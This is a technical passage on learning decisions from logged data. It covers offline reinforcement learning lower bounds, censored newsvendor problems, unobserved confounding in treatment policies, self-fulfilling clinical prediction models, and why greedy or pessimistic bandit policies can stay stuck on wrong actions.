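In that example the log contains no special states, so C is infinite. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove Chen and Jiang's conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using an instance where C is at most 16. The class contains only two value functions, and one of them is correct for every policy.

The learner makes only one real decision, at the start. The safe action leads to a state that pays about 3/8 at every later step. The risky action leads at random to one of many middle states, but only to those in a hidden reachable subset. From a reachable middle state, the next state is either X, which pays 1 for ever, or Y, which pays nothing. Middle states outside the subset lead to Z or Y instead. The log contains all middle states equally often, and the learner doesn't know which are reachable. There are two possible worlds:

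| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | Safe | Risky |

The overall frequencies are identical in both worlds. The rewards from Z differ, but the log contains none of them. Only repeated visits to the same middle state can distinguish the worlds. For example, two moves to X from one state are twice as common in world B. If there are far more middle states than records, hardly any state appears twice. Foster and colleagues prove that with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, every method loses a constant fraction of the maximum reward in at least one instance. A learner who could act would only need to try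 the risky action a few times.

The difficulty comes from what they call over-coverage, where the log includes states that no policy can reach and the learner can't distinguish them from the reachable ones. Their second theorem shows that even if the log contains only data that some mixture of policies could have produced, the number of records must still grow either with a power of S or exponentially with C or the effective horizon.

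Completeness fails here because applying one Bellman update to world A's value function gives 1/4 per step for reachable middle states and 3/4 for the others, and neither function in the class makes that distinction. A class that did would have to allow for every possible subset of reachable states. A class of dynamics models would have to do the same, which is why this result does not contradict the positive one for learned dynamics. With 1,000 middle states, half of them reachable, there are about 10²⁹⁹ possible subsets. The logarithm of the class size, which sets the number of records needed, is then about 690 and grows in proportion to the number of states.

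The problem becomes solvable again under different assumptions. If the dynamics are deterministic, the variance term that distorted the squared loss vanishes, and concentrability and realizability suffice. Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs only realizability and a stronger kind of coverage, in which no transition is much more likely to reach a state than the log is to contain that state. Other methods add a class of functions that estimate how often a policy visits each state relative to the log, but without prior knowledge this class may have to be very large.

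### Pessimism with a learned model

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) identifies two standard assumptions, coverage of all policies and completeness, and notes that earlier methods relaxed only one of them. When the dynamics are learned, pessimism removes the need to cover every policy, an approach Uehara and Sun study in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021).

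The learner first fits the dynamics by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss on the logged data. It keeps every model in the class that fits nearly as well as the best one, with a tolerance wide enough that the true model almost certainly remains. It then scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these models and picks the policy with the highest score.

The proof follows the same steps as for bandits. Regret is at most the error of one plausible model on the states the best policy visits, which the simulation lemma bounds. Only the best policy's coefficient, C*, appears, and regret is of order

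H² × √(C* × log|M| / n),

where |M| is the number of models in the class and n the number of records, up to constants and the allowance for failure. For H = 10, C* = 2 and a million candidate models, getting this down to 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 280,000 records.

The difficulty is computational as well as statistical. Finding the policy with the best worst-case performance over a large set of neural networks is much harder than fitting one network and planning with it.

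### A current case: borrowing data from related tasks

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) adds logs from related tasks to a small log from the target task. It estimates the value functions of all the tasks jointly with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. Among the actions that the behaviour policy took often enough, the learned policy picks the one with the highest estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

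Guo proves that the value lost by the choice in any one state is at most the sum of

- the coverage gap, which is how much worse the best permitted action is than the best action overall;
- the estimation errors on the best permitted action and on the chosen action;
- the pessimism penalty on the best permitted action.

The total loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest such sum, so with the γ of 0.95 in Guo's simulations, the bound multiplies each term by 20. The estimation error has already accumulated over the horizon, because a regression error of η in each round of fitted Q-iteration can become η/(1 − γ) in the final values. The bound on the loss from estimation therefore grows with the square of the horizon. An η of 0.01 allows an error of 0.2 in the values and a loss of 8 from estimation alone, out of a maximum of 20 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

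The error on the chosen action stays in the bound, unlike in the bandit proof, because Guo does not assume that the penalised estimate is a valid lower bound. More data from other tasks can shrink only the estimation errors and the penalty, and only up to a point. If two tasks' value functions have a correlation of 0.9 in the model, knowing one exactly still leaves 19% of the prior variance in the other. Controlling the regression errors also depends on approximate Bellman completeness.

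In the simulations, one of the four actions makes up only 3% of the target log, but this is above the 1% threshold for permitted actions. The coverage gap is therefore zero by design, and the experiment tests estimation and pessimism. On records of human decisions, the method had a higher average expected immediate payoff than learning from the target task alone. This payoff covers a single step, so the result gives no evidence about losses that build up over a horizon.

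### Reading a one-step score

An analyst can use a good held-out score in these bounds, but the required accuracy is hard to verify. The guarantee of 1 out of 100 above needed an excess log loss of 0.000002 per step. Even with the true probabilities for comparison, the analyst would need about a million held-out records for a difference that small to equal one standard error.

The score also doesn't show which of two models is better for planning. Suppose two models of the machine each assign 0.001 of the next-state probability to the wrong state. One leaves out breakdowns, so it overestimates the total by almost 5. The other confuses two working states that have the same future rewards, so its estimate is exact.

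*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping simulations short, training several models, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Over five steps with ε = 0.001, the simulation lemma limits the error to 0.01. However, the learner must then estimate the value of everything after the fifth step, using a method with the problems described above.

A more direct test is to simulate whole held-out runs from their first state and compare the predicted totals with the real ones. This checks how errors build up, but only over the states and actions that the behaviour policy produces. In the log of random button presses, a model that is wrong about the open lock would pass this test on all but about one run in a million.

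## What can no amount of logged data reveal?

More data of the same kind would eventually make up for the poor coverage in the logs for the lock that needs 20 correct presses and for the instance that Wang, Foster and Kakade built. Other gaps remain no matter how much data is logged.

No amount of logged data can identify the best action if two possible worlds would produce the same distribution of records but have different best actions. Every method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must choose badly in at least one.

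Logged data can't reveal the effect of an action that never appears in the log, unless some assumption ties it to other actions, as proportionality tied the 2 mg dose to the 1 mg dose. Identifiability can also fail when the log contains thousands of records of every action under consideration, because an action may have prevented part of the outcome from being observed, or people may have chosen it using information that nobody recorded.

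### Different demand, identical sales

Suppose a newsvendor faces daily demand spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each unit of unmet demand costs b = 4 and each unsold unit costs h = 1, so the critical ratio b/(b + h) is 0.8. The best order is 80, which costs 40 a day on average. The newsvendor doesn't know this and has never ordered more than 60. When it orders 60, it sells out on 40% of days, and on those days it learns only that demand was at least 60.

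Here are three possible worlds. In each, demand below 60 follows the true distribution, and only the unseen 40% differs.

| Where the unseen 40% of demand lies | Best order | Extra daily cost of ordering 60 | Extra cost of 80 | Extra cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Evenly between 60 and 100 (the truth) | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All at 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

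If the shop fitted one model to each row, all three would assign the same probability to every sales figure below 60 and a 40% chance to selling out an order of 60. Their log losses would be identical on any log with orders up to 60, in training and on held-out days, and their excess log loss on sales would be zero. They would still recommend three different orders. An analyst can break the tie by assumption. For example, a family that contains only uniform distributions starting at 0 would lead to an order of 80 after a modest number of days, but the shop can't check the part of the curve above 60 against its sales records.

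### The cost of never having ordered more

Hssaine and Sinclair calculate the extra cost this ambiguity can cause. They write λ for the largest past order and consider every demand distribution that matches the true one below λ and whose best order is at most M, an upper bound that the shop must know in advance. An order's worst-case regret is the most that its cost can exceed the cost of the best order for the same distribution, across all of these distributions. The minimax risk, Δ, is the lowest worst-case regret that any order can achieve.

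Write ρ for the critical ratio and G for the probability that demand is below λ. Their Theorem 1 divides the problem into two cases. If G is at least ρ, then Δ is 0, and the best order for the true distribution is also the best for every other distribution in the set. If G is below ρ, then

best hedging order = λ + (M − λ) × (ρ − G)/(1 − G),

Δ = h × (M − λ) × (ρ − G)/(1 − G).

Regret can therefore shrink to zero as records accumulate if and only if G reaches ρ. The exception is the degenerate case M = λ, where the shop already knows it never needs to order more than it has.

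In the example, G is 0.6 and the fraction (ρ − G)/(1 − G) is 0.2/0.4, or one half. With M at 100, the hedging order is 60 + 40/2 = 80 and Δ is 20, half the optimal daily cost, however many years of sales data the shop has. The table shows this. If the unseen demand is all at 60, ordering 80 leaves 20 more units unsold every day, at a cost of 20. If it is all at 100, ordering 80 instead of 100 saves 20 on 60% of days and loses 80 on the other 40%, a net loss of 20. A larger order would increase the loss in the first case, and a smaller one would increase it in the second. Hssaine and Sinclair prove that checking these two extremes is always enough to find the worst case.

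The hedging order of 80 happens to be optimal here because the formula gives the best order for unseen demand spread evenly between λ and M, and the true demand is spread that way. The shop can't know that, and if it chose a more cautious M of 200, the formula would give an order of 130 and a Δ of 70. Under the true demand, ordering 130 costs 80 a day, twice the optimal cost. Without an upper bound on demand, Δ is infinite.

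Whether the log is good enough also depends on the decision. If an unmet unit cost only 1, the critical ratio would be 0.5 and the best order would be 50, the median of demand. The same sales records would identify that order, because the median does not depend on how far the upper tail stretches.

### An algorithm that first tests what it can learn

The shop does not know G, so it has to estimate G to judge which case it is in. Hssaine and Sinclair's algorithm, Robust Censored Newsvendor, does this using the N days on which the shop ordered λ. On these days, sales were below λ exactly when demand was, so the share of those days with sales below λ, Ĝ, is an unbiased estimate of G. Including days with smaller orders would bias the estimate, since demand may have been 90 on a day when the shop stocked and sold 40 units.

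The algorithm sets a margin ζ = √(log(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ sets the allowed chance of error, and then compares Ĝ with ρ:

- if Ĝ is at least ρ + ζ, it orders the ρ quantile of sales on those N days;
- if Ĝ is below ρ − ζ, it puts Ĝ into the formula for the hedging order;
- if Ĝ is closer to ρ than the margin, it orders λ.

Ordering λ is safe in the unclear case because the true optimum and the hedging order both approach λ as G approaches ρ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm's worst-case regret is at most Δ plus a term proportional to ζ, and ζ shrinks like 1/√N. Hssaine and Sinclair also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

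In the example, with δ at 5%, their bound is 20 + 800ζ once N reaches 185. This is about 31 after 10,000 days at the largest order and about 21 after a million. More days of the same kind shrink the second term toward zero but do not reduce the 20.

Hssaine and Sinclair tested the algorithm on simulated demand spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with b = 9, h = 1 and M = 320. They also tested the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard statistical correction for censoring, which shifts the probability of each sold-out day onto the larger sales figures in the log. The estimator provides no information about demand above the largest order. With λ at about 70 and 500 days of data at that order, their algorithm's worst-case regret was 4.5% above Δ, and the Kaplan–Meier policy's was 200% above Δ.

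That gap depends on the measure as well as the method. Δ is about 170 in this test because M is more than three times the largest possible demand, and the hedging order is about 239. Under the simulation's actual demand, an order of 239 costs about 188 a day, while the Kaplan–Meier policy's order of about 70 costs about 66. The algorithm protects a shop against a demand of 320, which never occurs in the simulation. A shop with good reason to think M is much lower should use the lower value, which would shrink the advantage.

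When λ was above the true optimum of 89, the problem was identifiable and both methods came within about 0.2% of the optimal cost. At λ = 95, treating sales as demand still cost 11% more than the optimum because it included the censored days from smaller orders.

They also used three months of sales of perishable products from 898 Chinese grocery stores, where the average product sold out on 31% of days. With M set to 2.5 times the largest past order, the best order was identifiable for 83% of products at b = 3 but only 49% at b = 49. For the unidentifiable products at b = 49, the Kaplan–Meier policy's worst-case regret averaged at least 26 above Δ, compared with 1.89 above Δ for the new algorithm. For identifiable products, the Kaplan–Meier policy did better, with an average regret of at most 1.3, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 for the new algorithm. Products averaged fewer than four days at their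 largest order, too few for the test to work well. A variant that also uses days with smaller orders narrowed the difference between the policies on identifiable products only slightly, and not at all at b = 49. All of these comparisons use worst-case regret because the data don't include true demand.

### Where a longer log stops helping

Kumar and Mouchtaki take the worst case over all distributions of demand between 0 and a known maximum, scaled to 1, with the same distribution generating the log. They calculate exact worst-case regret for any number of records, whereas Hssaine and Sinclair prove bounds. The worst-case regret of the Kaplan–Meier policy levels off above zero after a few tens of records.

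The number of records needed to reach a given regret target falls sharply as past orders increase. Kumar and Mouchtaki set the target at a quarter of the regret that a shop could guarantee by knowing only the maximum demand. With a critical ratio of 0.9, the Kaplan–Meier policy needs 159 records if every past order was 0.78 of the maximum, 58 at 0.80, and 29 at 0.82. If past orders were below a certain threshold, no number of records is enough, so a shop near that threshold gains far more from stocking slightly more than from collecting another year of records.

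Stocking fully on a few days can improve the regret guarantee as much as stocking more every day. With a critical ratio of 0.8, 95 days at 0.7 of the maximum stock plus five at the maximum give essentially the same guarantee as 100 days at 0.9. This works only if the shop records stockouts. If it treats sales as demand, the censored days outweigh the informative ones, and regret converges to the same level whether the log contains one fully stocked day or ten. With heavy censoring, adding more censored days can raise the worst-case regret.

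All of these results assume that each past order was unrelated to that day's demand. If a manager ordered 60 only when a football match was due and never recorded the matches, sales on those days would show match-day demand, and a longer log would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

### When hidden information chose the action

The same problem arises with censoring removed entirely. If a doctor prescribes a drug mainly to sicker patients and the log omits how sick they were, the drug will look worse than it is. Statisticians call the missing variable an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the action and the outcome. Here is a log of 1,000 patients, split by a severity that the doctor saw but did not record:

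| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All patients, as logged | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. A model trained on the log is fitted only to the last row, so it predicts a recovery rate of 50% with the drug and 70% without it. Those predictions are exactly right for patients this doctor treats in the usual way, so the excess loss is zero. A greedy policy that uses them would withhold the drug from everyone, and 55% of patients would recover, compared with 65% if everyone received it.

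The earlier regret bounds fail here because they assume that the average outcome recorded after an action equals the average the action would produce if a new policy chose it. Poor coverage is not the cause, since each action makes up half of the log and the concentrability coefficient is 2 for a policy that always takes the same action. Pessimism relies on the same assumption and also fails. With 500 records per action, a 95% Hoeffding interval extends about 0.06 either side of each average, so the lower bounds favour withholding the drug. More records would only narrow the intervals around the wrong averages.

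The log also fits a world where severity doesn't matter and the drug cuts the recovery rate from 70% to 50%. That world would produce the same last row, so the analyst needs outside information to tell the two worlds apart. Assigning the drug by coin toss would provide it, because mild and severe cases would then be equally common among treated and untreated patients.

Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case of the opposite error, in which a harmful treatment looked beneficial. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, recount that an observational study in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, suggested that the therapy cut the incidence of coronary heart disease by 40–50%. Investigators stopped the treatment arm of the parallel randomised trial early because the incidence of the disease was dangerously high. One common explanation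 is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits, which the observational study did not capture.

### Bounds when the hidden influence is limited

An analyst who cannot rule out confounding may still be able to bound its strength. Kallus and Zhou assume that hidden information changed the odds of each treatment, given the recorded information, by at most a factor of Γ. Γ = 1 means hidden information had no influence. In the example, the overall odds of getting the drug were 1 to 1, but they were 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the assumption holds with Γ = 4.

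The method starts from inverse propensity weighting. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the drug, it weights each treated patient by one divided by their probability of treatment. Treated patients who were unlikely to get the drug count for more because they stand in for similar patients who did not get it. If the recorded probability is one half, the weight is 2 without confounding, but with confounding the true weight may be anywhere from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ.

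To find the highest recovery rate that fits the data, give the treated patients who recovered the largest weight and the others the smallest. The first weight is Γ times the second, so the odds of recovery rise by a factor of Γ. Reversing the weights lowers the odds by the same factor. In the example, this gives the following ranges:

| Γ | Recovery if everyone gets the drug | Recovery if no one does |
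|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 45–55% | 66–74% |
| 2 | 33–67% | 54–82% |
| 4 | 20–80% | 37–90% |

The ranges start to overlap at a Γ of about 1.5, and from there the log no longer determines which treatment is better.

Kallus and Zhou then choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret relative to a baseline, usually current practice. Suppose the baseline is to give everyone the drug. With Γ = 1.2, withholding it looks better even in the worst case, so the method withholds it and the recovery rate falls by ten percentage points. With Γ = 4, the method keeps the drug. If the baseline had been to give it to no one, the method would have kept that policy too with Γ = 4 and missed a real improvement.

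This matches the proven guarantee. If the size of outcomes and the flexibility of the policy class are limited, and every treatment had some minimum chance under the true probabilities, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, by a margin that shrinks like 1/√n with n records. The guarantee also requires the real confounding to stay within Γ, and more records do not shrink the range of possible effects.

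They tested the method on the hormone data by learning policies from the observational study and scoring them on the randomised trial. They made the outcome partly artificial by subtracting a fixed bonus from each treated woman's blood pressure to represent the therapy's other benefits. For moderate bonuses, ordinary methods did worse than treating no one, while the new method did better than treating no one at moderate values of Γ. When the bonus was large enough to make treatment good for nearly everyone, ordinary methods did better than the new method, whose cautious policy treated too few women.

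Like M in the newsvendor problem, Γ has to come from outside the log, so choosing it remains a judgement. To inform that judgement, Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age changed them more. An analyst who believes that no missing variable is as influential as age might then choose a Γ of 1.2.

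In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same limit on confounding and derive closed-form expressions for the worst-case average outcome and the worst-case improvement on a baseline. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the limit to the behaviour policy in every state of a sequential problem.

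### Predictions that come true because people act on them

An accurate prediction can lead to bad decisions when hidden factors influenced past actions. It can also cause harm when a model's users ignore the old treatment policy, even if that policy was simple and well known. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

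Suppose the two groups are of equal size. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without treatment. The others have a 40% chance with treatment and 20% without. The new policy cuts the overall six-month survival rate from 55% to 45%.

This policy would pass the usual check. Hospitals often evaluate a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The policy raises the AUC from about 0.65 to about 0.75 because it widens the difference between the groups. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

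The same change in AUC can mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a single yes-or-no patient feature, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one and the new policy is to treat only patients with a good prognosis. If doctors used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means harm, because the patients who are no longer treated must be doing worse. If doctors used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that the newly treated patients are doing better. A model that directs cholesterol drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack may lose accuracy because the drugs prevent some of the heart attacks it predicted.

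Calibration is more informative, but only about whether outcomes changed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival survive. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or it changes treatment only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment, so calibration fails. It would also fail if the policy had saved lives, so the hospital has to look at the outcomes to tell whether the policy helped or harmed patients.

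The recommended design is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of using the model, whatever its accuracy. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other policies and general trends may change at the same time.

Retraining on data from after deployment would hide the mistake in the radiotherapy example. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the new log would contain no treated patients from that group. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem for ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, patients who have had a stem-cell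 transplant may do worse because they no longer get it. Later improvements in ECMO could raise their chances, but the hospital would not see this because it would have no treated patients from that group.

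## Does a cautious policy correct its own mistakes after deployment?

A deployed policy keeps adding to its data, but the new data reveals where its model is wrong only if the actions it takes can produce evidence against those same actions. The hospital that stops giving ECMO to some patients gets no evidence against that decision, and the same can happen in a bandit with two actions.

### How a policy stays wrong for ever

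Suppose action A always pays 0.5 and the learner knows this. Action B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 0.1 per round on average, but the log contains only one trial of it. With probability 0.4, that trial paid 0, and the greedy policy then never takes B, as in Foster and Rakhlin's example. This case alone contributes 0.04 per round to the expected regret.

Even if B's first trial gives a reward of 1, the policy keeps taking B only until B's average falls below 0.5, then switches to A for good. Including these later switches, the policy ends up on A forever with probability 2/3, and its expected regret per round approaches 0.067.

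Researchers call this incomplete learning and first studied it in pricing. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts that Rothschild treated prices as bandit arms in 1974, and that McLennan later found incomplete learning even when the seller can choose from a continuous range of prices. It can also occur under the policy that is optimal for a known prior. That policy earns the most on average over all the demand patterns in the prior, but it can do poorly under the one pattern a seller actually faces.

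The trap also appears in current systems. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a retailer's software agent sets its own advertising bids. If it bids zero, it learns nothing more about clicks, however long it runs. The problem is easy to fix in this case, because a single positive bid is informative.

### Pessimism used online

A pessimistic policy is more likely than a greedy one to get stuck in this way. Suppose it ranks actions by the Hoeffding lower bound used earlier, with δ at 5%. A's lower bound is 0.5 because its reward is certain. B's lower bound is its average reward minus a penalty of 1.48/√N after N trials. If B's lower bound is below 0.5 in the first round, the policy takes A. It then gets no new data on B, so B's lower bound stays the same and the policy never takes B.

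| Trials of B in the log | Chance that the greedy policy ends up on A for ever | Chance that the pessimistic policy takes A from the first round on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 41% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses the same kind of example to bound the worst-case regret of the pessimistic rule. In the example, the best action has the fewest records, all the others have fixed rewards, and if the rule does not pick the best action in the first round, it never will.

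This is consistent with the offline guarantee, which limits the regret of each decision to 2b(a*), twice the penalty on the best action. For a single decision from a fixed log, that penalty is fixed. Over T rounds, the guarantee allows a loss of 2b(a*)T, and the policy never runs the trials that would reduce b(a*). With 100 trials of B averaging 0.6, the policy loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

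The usual online rule adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, and takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). A learner following this rule tries B because B might be good, and every trial shrinks B's penalty. Some algorithms for learners that start with logged data combine the two rules.

### When greedy choice is enough

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact criterion for whether a greedy policy gets stuck. The learner knows a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. In each round, it picks the function with the smallest squared error on the data so far and takes that function's best action.

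A suboptimal action is self-identifiable if knowing its exact average reward is enough to establish that it is suboptimal. This holds when every function in the class that matches the action's true average reward assigns a higher reward to some other action. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal actions are. If it is not, the class contains a false reward function, called a decoy, that ranks a suboptimal action highest and correctly predicts that action's average reward.

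Suppose actions A and B have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the learner knows that the averages add up to 1.1. This problem is self-identifiable, because a learner that keeps taking A learns that its average is 0.5, infers that B's is 0.6, and switches. If the learner knows nothing that links the two actions, there is a decoy in which A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.4.

Decoys also exist when the actions are linked. Suppose an advertiser chooses between two layouts and two colours, codes each choice as +1 or −1, and knows that the reward is a weighted sum of the two codes. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the best advert is (+1, +1), with a reward of 0.6, while (+1, −1) has a reward of 0.4. Weights of 0.2 and −0.2 also predict 0.4 for (+1, −1), but they make it the best advert. A learner that fits those weights early on will keep showing (+1, −1), and the results will stay consistent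 with those weights. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every linear bandit of this kind has a decoy.

Greedy choice succeeds without decoys because the policy eventually stops taking suboptimal actions. After the policy has taken a suboptimal action many times, that action's average observed reward is close to its true mean. Any function that is wrong about the action then has a large total squared error, while the true function's error stays small, so the fitted function must be right about the action. By self-identifiability, the fitted function ranks another action higher, and the policy stops taking the suboptimal one. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

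When there is a decoy, the policy can take the wrong action forever. This happens if the early results for the other actions resemble the decoy's predictions and the observed average for the action that is best under the decoy always stays close to its true value. These two events are independent and each has a positive probability, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

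That probability can be tiny, and the lower bound on it falls exponentially as the number of actions grows. The criterion therefore shows whether regret is eventually linear, but not how large it is. A greedy policy can fail this criterion and still do well for years, particularly if it starts with a large log.

Decoys can disappear when situations vary. In a linear contextual bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of features that change from round to round. If each action's features vary in every direction and independently of the other actions' features, the rewards from any policy eventually determine all the weights, so the problem is self-identifiable. This explains why earlier studies found that greedy policies do well when small random noise disturbs the features. But there can still be a decoy if one action's reward depends on a weight that affects no other action. Decoys are also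 common, even when situations vary, if no formula links distant actions. Slivkins and colleagues show this for rewards that are known only to change gradually between similar actions and situations.

They also found that when greedy choice succeeds, the greedy rule itself is not the main reason. On a self-identifiable problem, regret is sublinear for any algorithm that stops taking an action once the data have established its average reward and shown it to be suboptimal. An algorithm that estimates each action separately does not meet this condition. The pessimistic rule above estimates this way, so it would stay on A even if the two averages were known to add up to 1.1.

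### Why a short-sighted shop usually learns

Inventory control provides contrary evidence. A myopic shop orders whatever minimises today's expected cost under its current beliefs, without ordering extra to learn about demand. Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi study this policy in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, assuming that the shop starts with a correct prior over possible demand distributions and that demand is continuous.

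Under these assumptions, and a mild technical one, the myopic order converges to the best order with probability 1. Each day, the shop picks the order whose probability of covering demand, given everything it has seen, equals the critical ratio. Chance deviations average out, so in the long run the order covers demand on exactly that share of days. The shop's beliefs also settle, so the order approaches a fixed number. That number must be the best order, because only the best order covers demand on the right share of days. This holds even if the shop never learns the whole demand distribution, and also when unsold stock carries over to the next day.

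If the earlier newsvendor, with a critical ratio of 0.8 and demand spread evenly from 0 to 100, believed that 60 was the best order, it would expect to sell out on 20% of days. It actually sells out on 40% of days when it orders 60, so its sales contradict this belief. Past sales could not show how much to order, but they do show that 60 is too low, so a shop that is still ordering can order more and check again. A shop that wrongly believes an order is best always expects the wrong stockout rate for that order, so such a belief cannot act as a decoy.

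Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi also compared the total cost of the myopic policy with that of the best possible policy, which orders more at first in order to learn. They used a standard family of demand distributions (the Weibull) and horizons of up to 100 periods. The best policy usually cost only a fraction of a percent less, because both policies learned at about the same speed. The gap approached 10% only when the shop knew little about average demand, demand varied little from day to day, and unsold units were expensive enough to keep orders low. In that case, a few large orders would have revealed nearly everything about demand.

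Not observing lost sales cost far more than ordering short-sightedly. The paper concludes that a firm may gain more from recording lost sales than from calculating an optimal ordering policy.

### Why whole units make exploration necessary

The convergence result depends on continuous demand. If demand can equal the order, a shop can sell out without losing a sale, as in the earlier newsvendor example, where demand was exactly 60 on 40% of days.

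This can happen whenever demand comes in whole units. Suppose the critical ratio is 0.75, and a shop orders 15 cakes a day and sells out on 40% of days. If exactly 15 customers come on 20% of days, demand is at most 15 on 80% of days, and 15 cakes are enough. If exactly 15 come on 5% of days, demand is at most 15 on 65% of days, and the shop should order more, even though its sales figures are the same as in the first case.

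Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, measure what this costs. Their shop has no prior, and they take the worst case over a class of demand distributions in which the best order is clearly better than its neighbours. Over T days, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as follows:

| What the shop sees | Continuous demand | Demand in whole units |
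|---|---|---|
| All demand | log T | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Sales only | log T | log T |
| Sales and whether it lost any | log T | Stays below a fixed limit |

With continuous demand, censoring does not change the growth rate of regret because the shop can always tell which way to move its order. A known policy lowers the order by a small step times h after a day with leftovers and raises it by the same step times b after a stockout. For the newsvendor above, with h = 1 and b = 4, an order of 60 leads to leftovers on 60% of days and stockouts on 40%, so the order rises by an average of 4 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 step per day. At 80, the average change is zero.

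When the shop orders in whole units, it can tell from its sales whether its order is too high but not whether it is too low. To find out, it must sometimes order more than it thinks best. The chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of these trials, so the shop needs about log T of them to keep the expected loss from a wrong conclusion small over the remaining days. Besbes and Muharremoglu propose a policy that alternates long periods of ordering its best estimate with short periods of ordering more.

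The shop doesn't need these trials if it records whether any customer left without a cake. In the example, some customers leave empty-handed on 20% of days in the first case and 35% in the second. Sales from an order of 15 plus this record give the same information as sales from an order of 16, without the extra cake.

In simulations, Besbes and Muharremoglu divided the same demand into finer units, up to 10,000 possible values. The stockout record helped less as the units got smaller. Regret grew roughly logarithmically regardless of what the shop could observe.

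The short-sighted shop is therefore protected by the information its own order gives about neighbouring orders. A shop that treats sales as demand discards this information, so the convergence result does not apply to it. In the bandit with actions A and B, taking one action gave no information about the other.

### Rationing exploration

An organisation that needs to experiment can still limit how much it risks. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a company that wants to test new web pages without falling more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. After every round t, the total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is the largest share the company can afford to lose, here 0.1.

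Conservative UCB keeps a budget, the amount by which its total reward exceeds this minimum. In each round, it finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound and calculates what the budget would be after taking it, using lower confidence bounds for every action other than the default. If the result is not negative, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

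Let A be the default in the earlier example, with α = 0.1 and no earlier trials of B. Each round of A adds 0.05 to the budget. The first trial of B might earn nothing, which would cost 0.45, so the algorithm takes A nine times before it tries B. Later trials need less saving because the lower bound on B rises. If B's average stays at 0.6 and the penalty is the simple one used above, the algorithm needs a total of about 73 rounds of A, and the last comes before the 25th trial or so of B. Those rounds cost 7.3 in regret. A policy stuck on A loses the same amount in its first 73 rounds and then goes on losing. (The actual algorithm uses wider intervals, which must hold in every round, so it would save for longer.)

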